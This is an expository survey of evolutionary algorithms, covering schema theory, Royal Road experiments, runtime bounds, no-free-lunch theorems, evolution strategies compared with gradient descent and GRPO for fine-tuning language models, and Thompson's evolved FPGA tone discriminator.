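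In the previous section's worked example, strings A and B match `****11**`. Their average fitness is 5.5 and the population's is 4, so selection alone should raise the number of matching strings from 2 to 2.75. Only one of the seven possible cuts separates the two fixed positions, and each bit mutates with probability 1/32, so the theorem guarantees an expected number of at least 2.2. It guarantees nothing for `1******1`, which matches A and D, because every cut falls between the two fixed positions.

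A building block is a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness. While its advantage lasts, the number of strings containing it grows exponentially. Each eight-bit string matches 2^8 = 256 schemata, so a single evaluation gives some information about all of them, an effect Holland called implicit parallelism. The building-block hypothesis goes further than the schema theorem: it holds that genetic algorithms succeed because crossover joins these blocks together.

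The schema theorem doesn't establish the building-block hypothesis. It gives a lower bound on the expected number of copies of a schema in the next generation, but leaves out the new combinations that crossover creates, and the hypothesis is about those combinations. The theorem also covers only one generation, and a schema's average fitness changes as the rest of the population does.

Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, gives a case in which the schema theorem holds but the search is useless. Suppose one string has high fitness, all others have the same low fitness, and the population already contains the good string. Schemata that match it have above-average fitness, so they spread as the theorem predicts. But crossing the good string with others mostly produces more bad strings. Altenberg also shows that the theorem follows from Price's equation, with a trait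 that is 1 for strings that match the schema and 0 for the rest, and that like Price's equation it is true of both good and bad searches.

According to Altenberg, evolutionary search can beat random search only if fit parents are more likely than chance to have very fit offspring. Whether they are depends on how well the encoding, mutation and crossover suit the problem. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) argues that the hypothesis needs fitness functions with many basic building blocks that usually combine well, and that the theorem gives no reason to expect such functions.

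White replies that later, exact versions of the schema theorem include the strings that crossover creates, and that the building-block hypothesis is vague enough to be true in some form. But even an exact count of schemata can't show that a particular problem has useful building blocks.

### The Royal Road experiments

Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland tested the hypothesis on a problem they designed to suit it. The Royal Road function R1 divides a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. Each block of eight ones adds 8 to the fitness, and an incomplete block adds nothing. A genetic algorithm should be able to find different blocks in different strings and combine them by crossover.

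The genetic algorithm did much worse than a simple hill-climber, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the result unless it is worse. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* that the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations over 200 runs, while the hill-climber needed 6,179.

Two other hill-climbers never finished within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, explain that these accepted only improvements, and most single changes to an incomplete block don't change the score. The successful hill-climber also accepted changes that made no difference, so it could wander across such plateaus until it completed a block. This takes about 301 evaluations for one block. As the search completes more blocks, it wastes more mutations on them, so the expected total for all eight is

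$$301 \times 8 \times \left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac18\right) \approx 6{,}500$$

The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population and spread the zeros it had in other blocks. The population then lost partial progress that other strings had made on those blocks.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast an ideal genetic algorithm would be. It would draw a new random string each time, recognise any completed block and immediately cross it into a saved string. It would need about 700 evaluations, because it checks each random string for all eight blocks at once. No real algorithm can do this, since it requires knowing in advance which blocks matter.

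They then tried to get closer to the ideal with a 128-bit version in which completing a block raised fitness only slightly, so that no string quickly took over the population. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third of four levels much faster than the hill-climber, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither completed the fourth within a million evaluations. Combining blocks can therefore help, but only if selection is weak enough to preserve different blocks in different strings.

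The original result came from an artificial problem, but Juels and Wattenberg found that simple hill-climbing also matched or beat published genetic algorithms on factory scheduling and on a standard test from genetic programming.

### What theorists can prove about the simplest algorithm

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has one parent and one child, so theorists call it the (1+1) EA. It starts with a random string of *n* bits. In each generation it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the original with the copy unless the copy is less fit. On average one bit flips, but sometimes several do, so the algorithm can in principle reach any string from any other.

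Let fitness be the number of ones, and suppose that *i* zeros remain. The child is certainly better if exactly one of these zeros flips and nothing else changes. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, show that the chance of this is

$$i\cdot\frac1n\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n-1}\ge\frac{i}{en}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most *en*/*i* evaluations. Adding the waits from *n* zeros down to one gives at most

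$$en\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)\approx en\ln n$$

The same kind of sum gave 3,000 copies for the weasel program. For *n* = 100 it gives 1,410 evaluations, which is too high because a random string already has about 50 ones and a mutation may correct two zeros at once. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) provides a more exact formula, which gives about 1,070 evaluations for a space of 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, possible strings.

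Very slow runs are rare. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024) gives a theorem for any process that is expected to cover at least a fraction *δ* of its remaining distance in each step, even if some steps go backwards. Here *δ* is 1/(*en*), and the theorem implies that fewer than 1% of runs with 100 bits need more than about 2,600 evaluations. Even if each bit adds a different positive amount to fitness, the expected time is still at most *en* ln *n* plus a term proportional to *n*.

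Other landscapes take far longer. Suppose fitness counts only the 1s before the first 0. This resembles an adaptation whose parts are useful only in a fixed order. At each stage, fitness can't improve until one particular bit flips, so the time grows as *n*².

Now suppose that fitness rises with the number of ones until only *k* zeros remain, then drops, and is highest when all bits are ones. Once *k* zeros remain, the algorithm must flip all of them in one mutation to improve. Lehre and Oliveto bound the expected time for this between *n*^*k* and *e* × *n*^*k*.

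If one string is fitter than the rest, which are all equally fit, the search has no guidance. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites a result that an evolutionary algorithm takes about 1.58 × 2^*n* evaluations to find the best string. Listing every string would take at most 2^*n*. The algorithm is slower because more than a third of its children are copies of their parents.

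A trap function is harder still, because fitness rises with the number of *zeros* but the all-ones string is the fittest. Selection leads the search to the all-zeros string, which is the farthest from the solution, and all *n* bits must flip at once to reach the solution from there.

| Landscape | Growth with *n* | Approximate evaluations for *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | *n* ln *n* | 1,070 |
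| Ones before the first zero | *n*² | 8,600 |
| Gap of 2 bits | *n*² | 27,000 |
| Gap of 5 bits | *n*⁵ | 26 billion |
| Single isolated peak | 2^*n* | 2 × 10^30 |
| Trap | *n*^*n* | 10^200 |

### When crossover provably helps

Crossover can make the gap much easier to cross. Suppose two parents at the edge of a five-bit gap each have five zeros, with no zero in the same place, so they differ in ten positions. If crossover takes each bit at random from one parent or the other, the child receives a one in all ten positions with probability 1/2^10, or one in 1,024. Mutation alone needs about 26 billion attempts. For a gap of *k* bits, the chance with crossover is 1/4^*k*, however long the string is.

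This works only if the parents' zeros are in different places, and a population at the edge of the gap tends to fill up with relatives of one string. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener gave the first proof that crossover helps on this landscape. According to *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), their argument required crossover to be unrealistically rare, so that mutation could diversify the population between crossovers. Later work showed that crossover followed by mutation can itself create diversity. *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024) proves that a modified genetic algorithm keeps its population almost as diverse as possible, and obtains a runtime bound that grows as 4^*k* when the gap is wide.

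Crossing a gap is an unusually favourable case because the search ends as soon as crossover succeeds. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that on other problems the search has to continue after a successful crossover, generally with a less diverse population. *How Population Diversity Influences the Efficiency of Crossover* (2024) describes proofs that crossover speeds up the search only by a constant factor when fitness is the number of ones.

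Hwang and colleagues cite a more natural example, finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places. An algorithm with crossover needs at most on the order of *n*³ log *n* evaluations, while the (1+1) EA needs on the order of *n*⁴. Crossover helps because shortest routes are building blocks for longer ones. If the shortest route from A to C passes through B, it consists of the shortest routes from A to B and from B to C.

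### The no-free-lunch theorems

No search method is best on every landscape. David Wolpert and William Macready published the standard proof in 1997. Consider a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores and all the functions that assign a score to each candidate. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be any two search algorithms that never evaluate the same candidate twice. Then for every number of evaluations *m* and every sequence of scores *y*₁, …, *y_m*,

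$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f,a_1)=\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f,a_2)$$

where the sum runs over all the functions. If every function is equally likely, both algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. They therefore have the same average performance by any measure that depends only on the scores.

For example, if three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. If an algorithm tests the first candidate and finds a score of 1, four functions remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and the same is true of the third, so the first score doesn't help the algorithm choose which candidate to test next.

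The theorems don't make all methods equal on real problems, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible functions. Almost all possible functions look like random tables, in which similar candidates have unrelated scores. There are 2^(2^100) ways to give every 100-bit string a score of 0 or 1, and programs of up to a billion bits can compute only a tiny fraction of them. Engineers can usually write their fitness functions as short programs or measure them in a physical system, where small changes to a wing often have small effects on drag.

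In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley identified exactly which sets of functions make all methods equal on average. For every function in such a set, the set must also include every function made by shuffling the scores among the candidates. A set containing only the counting-ones function fails this test, because shuffling the scores removes the hill and so produces a different function. The theorems still imply that a method that does better than average on smooth landscapes must do worse on others, as the (1+1) EA does on the trap. As Altenberg also concluded, an evolutionary algorithm beats random search only when its mutations and crossover suit the problem.

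### How long evolution needs to find new functions

Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens (2010) made a similar calculation for biology in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answering the claim that evolution would need an exponential number of trials. In their model, a genome is a word of *L* letters with *K* possibilities for each. In every round, each wrong letter changes at random and each correct letter stays. All the letters improve in parallel, so the expected number of rounds is about *K* ln *L*. With 20,000 letters and 40 possibilities, that is about 400 rounds, compared with 40^20,000 possible words.

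This refutes the claim that time must grow exponentially with genome length. But like the weasel program, the model assumes that every correct letter is useful regardless of the others and that selection preserves each one as soon as it appears.

*The time scale of evolutionary innovation* (Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Nowak and colleagues, 2014) reports a less optimistic result for other landscapes: the time to discover a new function often grows exponentially with sequence length, even if there are many suitable targets with broad slopes around them. The time grows much more slowly if some process keeps supplying starting sequences only a few changes from a target. Gene duplication can do this, because an extra copy of a working gene can change while the original keeps performing its function. Similarly, a duplication in Lenski's bacteria placed an existing citrate gene beside a suitable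 genetic switch.

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which biological mechanisms can evolve efficiently. He imagined an ideal rule for how an organism should respond to every combination of conditions. In his model, selection compares slightly different rules only by their overall performance. A class of rules is evolvable if a population can get close to any ideal rule in the class with numbers of organisms and generations that grow only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

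Suppose all combinations of signals are equally common, and the ideal rule is to produce an enzyme only when three particular signals are all present. Rules like this are evolvable, because a partly correct rule does better than a poor one. Valiant showed that this isn't true of rules that produce the enzyme only when an *odd number* of certain signals are present. A rule of this kind that is wrong about even one signal agrees with the ideal in exactly half of all cases, so selection can't favour it over a rule that is wrong about more of them.

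Even reaching a *local* optimum can take too long. *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Artem Kaznatcheev, 2019) describes landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill path to it from every genotype. On some of them, a population that always adopts the fittest available mutation, or a random beneficial one, still follows an exponentially long path. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, there are also rugged landscapes on which no evolutionary process can reach a local optimum quickly. Kaznatcheev suggests this could explain why fitness keeps rising in long experiments such as Lenski's.

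These are worst-case results. On Peck and Waxman's most rugged landscape, by contrast, a population reaches a local optimum after about 17 beneficial mutations. Nobody knows how common Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes are in nature.

The results also assume a fixed landscape. Toffoli argues that natural selection works fastest when species change the landscape themselves. If a tree grows taller than its neighbours and gets more light, its descendants make the whole forest taller, and the next tree has to grow taller still to gain the same advantage. The population then faces a series of harder tests, none too far beyond what it can already do.

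### Neutral networks

A population may also get past a local optimum without crossing a valley. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with equal fitness, connected by single mutations. Genetic drift can carry a population through the network until it reaches a genotype one mutation away from a fitter one. The successful hill-climber on the Royal Road moved across plateaus this way.

Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues studied such networks in RNA in the 1990s. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on which of its bases pair up. There are 4^100, or 1.6 × 10^60, sequences of 100 bases, but only about 7 × 10^23 possible shapes by a theoretical count, an average of some 10^36 sequences per shape. In their computer models, the sequences for common shapes formed networks that extended through most of the space of sequences and passed close to sequences for many other shapes.

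Erik Schultes and David Bartel (2000) tested the idea with two RNA enzymes that had different shapes and catalysed different reactions. They designed a sequence that could fold into either shape and weakly catalyse both reactions. From this sequence, they reached each original enzyme in about 40 changes, altering one or two bases at a time, and the molecules stayed active almost all the way. The two enzymes' networks therefore come very close to each other, but this doesn't show that evolution would find the route unaided.

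However, equal fitness gives a search no direction. If the five-bit gap were flat instead of a valley, all strings with one to five zeros would be equally fit. Using the formula in *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018), the (1+1) EA would then need roughly 130 million evaluations for 100 bits. That is about 200 times faster than crossing the valley but still slow, because 95% of the strings on the plateau have five zeros and the only better string has none. Neutral networks help most when improvements can be reached from many points on them.

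Drift along a network can make evolution look as if it has stopped. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) describes long periods of constant fitness interrupted by sudden innovations as common in both natural and artificial evolution. A flat fitness curve may therefore mean that the population is stuck on a peak, or that its genotypes are still changing but it has not yet found a route to higher fitness.

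## Evolution and gradient descent in training neural networks

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which nobody knows how to choose by reasoning. An evolutionary algorithm could search for good values, but engineers train almost all large networks by gradient descent because it gets far more information from each test.

### What one backward pass provides

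To train a network on an example, a computer runs the network forward and measures the error in its output. The error comes from a long chain of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions, so the computer can use calculus to find how much the error would change if any one parameter changed slightly. Backpropagation does this from the last operation to the first, reusing intermediate results. A single backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass and gives a derivative for every parameter. These derivatives together form the gradient, and gradient descent changes all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error.

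An evolutionary algorithm also runs the network forward, but it gets only one number back, the network's score. Suppose a network with a billion parameters scores 71 and a mutated copy scores 72. The scores don't show which of the billion changes helped. Testing the parameters one at a time would take a billion forward passes.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Evolution strategies can nevertheless estimate the gradient by averaging over many mutants. Let *θ* be the list of parameters, *f* the fitness and *g* its gradient. Each mutant has parameters *θ* + *σε*, where *σ* is the step size and *ε* is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *σ* is small, then

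$$f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx f(\theta) + \sigma\, g\cdot\varepsilon$$

Now multiply both sides by *ε*/*σ* and average over many mutants. The term with *f*(*θ*) disappears, because the noise is positive as often as negative. In the other term, each parameter's noise multiplies itself, which gives 1 on average, and multiplies the noise of other parameters, which gives 0. What remains is the gradient, so with *N* mutants

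$$g \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The algorithm then moves *θ* a short distance in this direction and starts again with new mutants.

For example, suppose a two-parameter network has a current score of 10 and a true gradient of (3, 1). The search uses a *σ* of 0.1 and tests each random change together with its mirror image.

| Noise | Score | Score of mirror image | Difference ÷ 2*σ* | Estimated gradient |
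|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.2) | 10.27 | 9.73 | 2.7 | (1.35, 3.24) |
| (1.4, −0.3) | 10.39 | 9.61 | 3.9 | (5.46, −1.17) |

Neither pair gives a good estimate, but their average is about (3.4, 1.0). Pairing each mutant with its mirror image cancels the starting score of 10. Without its mirror image, the first mutant would contribute (51, 123), nearly all of it from that starting score. Subtracting the population's average score has a similar effect.

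### How noise grows with dimension

The estimate in the example was accurate by luck. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, analyse the error of such estimates when fitness is locally linear. With *d* parameters and *N* mirrored pairs, the expected squared error is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the gradient. For two parameters and two pairs this is 1.5, so the error is typically larger than the gradient. For a billion parameters and 30 pairs, the error is typically about 5,800 times as long as the gradient.

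Evolution may still work for large networks, because most of this error may be harmless. A random step in a direction that barely affects fitness does almost no harm. Noise does damage where fitness curves downwards on both sides, as on a ridge. If fitness curves in only *k* directions, the damage grows with *k*/*N* instead of *d*/*N*, so a network with a billion parameters can be easy to improve if *k* is small.

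### When selection follows the gradient

The Price equation shows why selection on small mutations resembles gradient ascent. If the mutants differ from *θ* only by small independent noise with variance *σ*², the average of parameter *i* changes by its covariance with relative fitness, which is *σ*²*g_i* divided by average fitness. Selection therefore moves the population's average along the gradient. In nature, some traits vary more than others and many vary together, so the direction of change shifts from the gradient towards the directions with the most heritable variation.

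*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for mutations that a program accepts or rejects one at a time. In the limit of small mutations, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, and its average over many runs is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise.

The approximation needs mutations that are equally likely in all directions, and enough mutants or generations to average out the noise. Fitness must also be close to linear across the spread of mutants. That becomes harder in large networks, because a mutant's typical distance from its parent is *σ*√*d*. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, under mild conditions, the average update approaches the gradient if *σ* shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as networks grow.

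Kaya and Hashemi measured the direction on blocks of 256 parameters in a language model. The average over 8,192 pairs pointed almost the same way as the gradient from backpropagation, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means exactly the same direction). In full training runs, raising the step size *σ* from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70–100%.

With larger mutations, evolution strategies climb a smoothed landscape, in which the height of each point is the average fitness of the mutants around it. A peak of height 10 is then worse than a plateau of height 8 if the mutants around the peak have an average fitness below 8. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) stresses this difference from methods that use tiny changes to measure a slope. Smoothing also helps when fitness changes in jumps, as the number of correct answers on a test does. The derivative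 of such a score is zero almost everywhere, but the average score of the mutants can change gradually.

### Game-playing networks

Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to deep networks that controlled simulated robots and played video games, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It performed about as well as reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a network from rewards. It also ran well on many computers at once, because they had to exchange only scores. Each computer could reconstruct the others' mutations from their random seeds.

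Zhang, Clune and Stanley, at Uber, tested how closely the OpenAI evolution strategy followed gradient descent (*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2017). They used handwritten digit recognition, where the true gradient is available. With a large enough population, the evolution strategy came close to gradient descent and reached 99% accuracy.

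Uber also tested a simple genetic algorithm that used mutation without crossover. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such and colleagues (2017) used it to evolve networks with over four million parameters that played Atari games and made a simulated humanoid walk. With novelty search added, the algorithm solved a deceptive problem on which reward-maximising algorithms failed.

### Language models with billions of parameters

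Language models have about a thousand times as many parameters as Uber's networks. Companies first train language models to predict text and then fine-tune them for particular tasks, often with reinforcement learning. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. The training program scores the answers and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. Neither GRPO nor evolution strategies need a derivative of the score. GRPO adds randomness to the words of the answers, whereas evolution strategies add it to the model's parameters.

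In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of seven models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion each, with a population of only 30. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for the reinforcement learning method GRPO and 18 for an older one, PPO. Evolution strategies beat both methods on every model, and in most cases matched their results with less than a fifth as many evaluations. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolutionary run but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model.

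Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce this advantage. They used Qiu's code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO, and trained two models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. Both studies trained the following models on Countdown.

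| Model | Study | Best GRPO accuracy | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO's accuracy was 2.6 times as high in the second as in the first. This suggests that the first study's GRPO baseline was weak, though the evaluations may also have differed. The claim that evolution strategies need fewer evaluations depends on the same baseline.

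Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, using the same amount of computation for each. On average, GRPO improved the accuracy of a model's first answer more, but evolution strategies did better when a model had 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, average first-answer accuracy over six tasks rose from 44.1% to 47.1% with GRPO and to 45.9% with evolution strategies. With 32 attempts, the success rate fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO but rose to 80.4% with evolution strategies. GRPO tends to concentrate a model on fewer kinds of answer. However, evolution strategies slightly lowered the average first-answer accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters.

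Researchers also disagree about how much a model's other abilities suffer. Abdi and colleagues found that a model's score on an unrelated test kept falling long after its Countdown score had levelled off, eventually by about 10%. Its parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far as they did under GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain such movement partly as a random walk in directions that hardly affect the reward. Ba and colleagues measured movement about 40 times that of GRPO, and their models mostly kept their other abilities. They could undo most of the parameter changes, starting with the smallest, before accuracy fell noticeably. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting, which is plausible because that model was trained on only 200 examples.

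### Making a large population affordable

Testing thousands of mutants of a large model is slow because graphics processors are fastest when they apply the same parameters to many inputs, and each mutant has its own parameters. Sarkar and colleagues solved much of this problem with a method called EGGROLL, which multiplies a random column by a random row to produce the noise for a whole table of parameters. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. The processor applies the shared parameters to all inputs at once and adds a correction for each mutant that takes little computation. This made training up to a hundred times faster, at as much as 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

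Although each mutation is very restricted, the sum of many is not. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for a table of this size.

With EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using populations of up to 1,048,576. Its parameters were eight-bit integers, which ordinary gradient descent can't adjust directly. The model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of a different design trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. However, the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Both results are poor, since the file-compression program gzip needs only about 3 bits per byte for ordinary English text.

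EGGROLL did better at fine-tuning. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on one processor, compared with 64 for GRPO, because it did not have to store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. The model, RWKV-7, has a design that particularly suits EGGROLL. On the more common transformer design, the two methods performed similarly. After 12 hours of fine-tuning with EGGROLL on 32 processors, a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 improved from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Sarkar and colleagues could not compare this result with GRPO, whose optimiser needed too much memory.

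Kaya and Hashemi then dropped the mirror images and compared each mutant with the average of the others, so that every evaluation tested a new direction. In about 29 hours, they made 523 updates to a 14-billion-parameter model instead of 200, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 52.8% instead of 44.7%. They compared their method only with EGGROLL, so the result doesn't settle how evolution strategies compare with GRPO.

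### Why small populations can be enough

A population of 30 should be far too small to optimise billions of parameters if all of them matter equally. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) estimates that during fine-tuning, a model moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one. It can still improve as fast as possible if the steps are small enough to limit the harm from curvature. *Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from similar geometry but argues that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable in large models. The sensitivity to step size supports the claim of instability, but several groups have measured gains, so "ineffective" is too strong.

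Training on text seems to leave a model in a region where many different changes improve it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, attribute this partly to the small number of directions that dominate improvements in reward. In the comparison by Ba and colleagues, reducing the population from 64 to 16 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

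Random search does not always find useful changes to a trained model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a search that made 300 random changes to each model at several step sizes and kept the best 20. In 12 of 18 models, the search found changes that improved results on school mathematics problems, including new ones. For the three behaviours that required the most precise changes, it found none in any model.

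The population needed also depends on the type of score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that earlier work succeeded with a single mirrored pair when the score was fine-grained, but seemed to need about 30 mutants when answers could only pass or fail. With pass-or-fail scores, both members of a pair often get the same result, and the pair then provides no information.

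### Where evolution is worth using

Evolution is most useful when backpropagation has no usable gradient, as in networks that use eight-bit integers. Spiking neural networks are another case, because their neurons either fire or don't. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to them. Evolution also suits systems that combine a network with ordinary software, because it can score the system as a whole.

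Evolution strategies have a weaker advantage in handling delayed rewards, because although they need only a final score, so does GRPO. Qiu and colleagues argue that long answers make reinforcement learning noisier because it adds randomness at every word, whereas evolution strategies mutate the network once per answer. That may help, but in the later comparisons, first answers from networks trained with evolution strategies are not generally more accurate.

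Evolution usually wastes computation when a precise gradient is available. When a network trains on text, every word gives it an error to learn from, and one backward pass uses all these errors to compute which way to adjust each parameter. An evolutionary search that reduces a whole passage to one score discards most of that information.

Many projects therefore use both methods. Gradient descent can't easily choose the number of layers in a network, or hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step), so an evolutionary algorithm varies these while gradient descent trains the weights. In DeepMind's population-based training, introduced in 2017, many networks train side by side. The algorithm periodically replaces the weights and settings of the worst networks with those of the best, then slightly changes the copied settings. Training doesn't have to restart for every new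 setting, but a search over architectures may need a complete training run to evaluate each one.

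## Evolved designs that work for reasons nobody planned

An evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so it can improve a physical device whose behaviour nobody can calculate. In the 1990s researchers began to evolve electronic circuits directly on chips. Some of the circuits worked well even though the researchers could not explain how.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known experiment took place at the University of Sussex in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can change at any time. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Eighteen bits set a cell's function and connections,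 so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any string.

The circuit had to produce a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate. Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to cross a cell, so it could pass through all 100 cells in turn within half a microsecond, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100 microseconds.

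The search was a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 50. It copied the best string unchanged into each new generation and chose the parents of the other 49 by rank. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and each offspring received 2.7 mutations on average. To score a string, the computer loaded it into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score was proportional to

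$$\left|\,k_1 \bar V_{1} - k_2 \bar V_{10}\,\right|$$

where the two voltages are the averages for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal constants. Thompson adjusted the constants so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output scored zero. Without this correction, a slight bias in the measurement made such circuits a local optimum from which the search never escaped. Earlier attempts that recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold also failed, probably because they gave no credit for small improvements.

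The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held the output almost steady for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. Thompson thought a digital designer would find the later waveforms absurd. By generation 2,800, the high and low outputs had swapped, which did not affect the score because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 of the 10^542 possible strings.

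Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. He first removed everything with no connected path to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and kept the change if the score did not fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson checked them by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Only 32 cells were necessary.

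Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value severely impaired the circuit, even though the result of its logic function was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the temperature range of the run, which spanned about 10°C and was centred on 31°C. At 43°C, the output for one tone sometimes flipped briefly to the wrong voltage, and at 23.5°C the same happened with the other tone. When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it did worse on another chip of the same model. But another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new part of the chip,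 and 100 more generations restored perfect performance there.

### What later analysis explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out much of the mechanism. The circuit responds to how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slower tone and 50 in each cycle of the faster one. Strangely, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within a few tens of nanoseconds of the input going high, and stays inactive until the input falls. Yet the output has the right value within 200 nanoseconds of that fall.

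One group of cells begins to oscillate when the input falls, and the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation depend on how long the input was high. Other cells turn differences in the oscillation into a steady voltage. The apparently unconnected cells lie beside the paths between these groups and slightly alter the signal delays.

Thompson and Layzell could not work out how the first group retained a trace of the pulse's length. They guessed that a small unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip charged or discharged slowly. A computer simulation of the circuit could not tell the tones apart, and neither could a copy they built from separate chips. Their partial explanation was still useful because it showed that the logic returns to the same state in every cycle, so the circuit is very unlikely to fail suddenly after a long period of normal operation.

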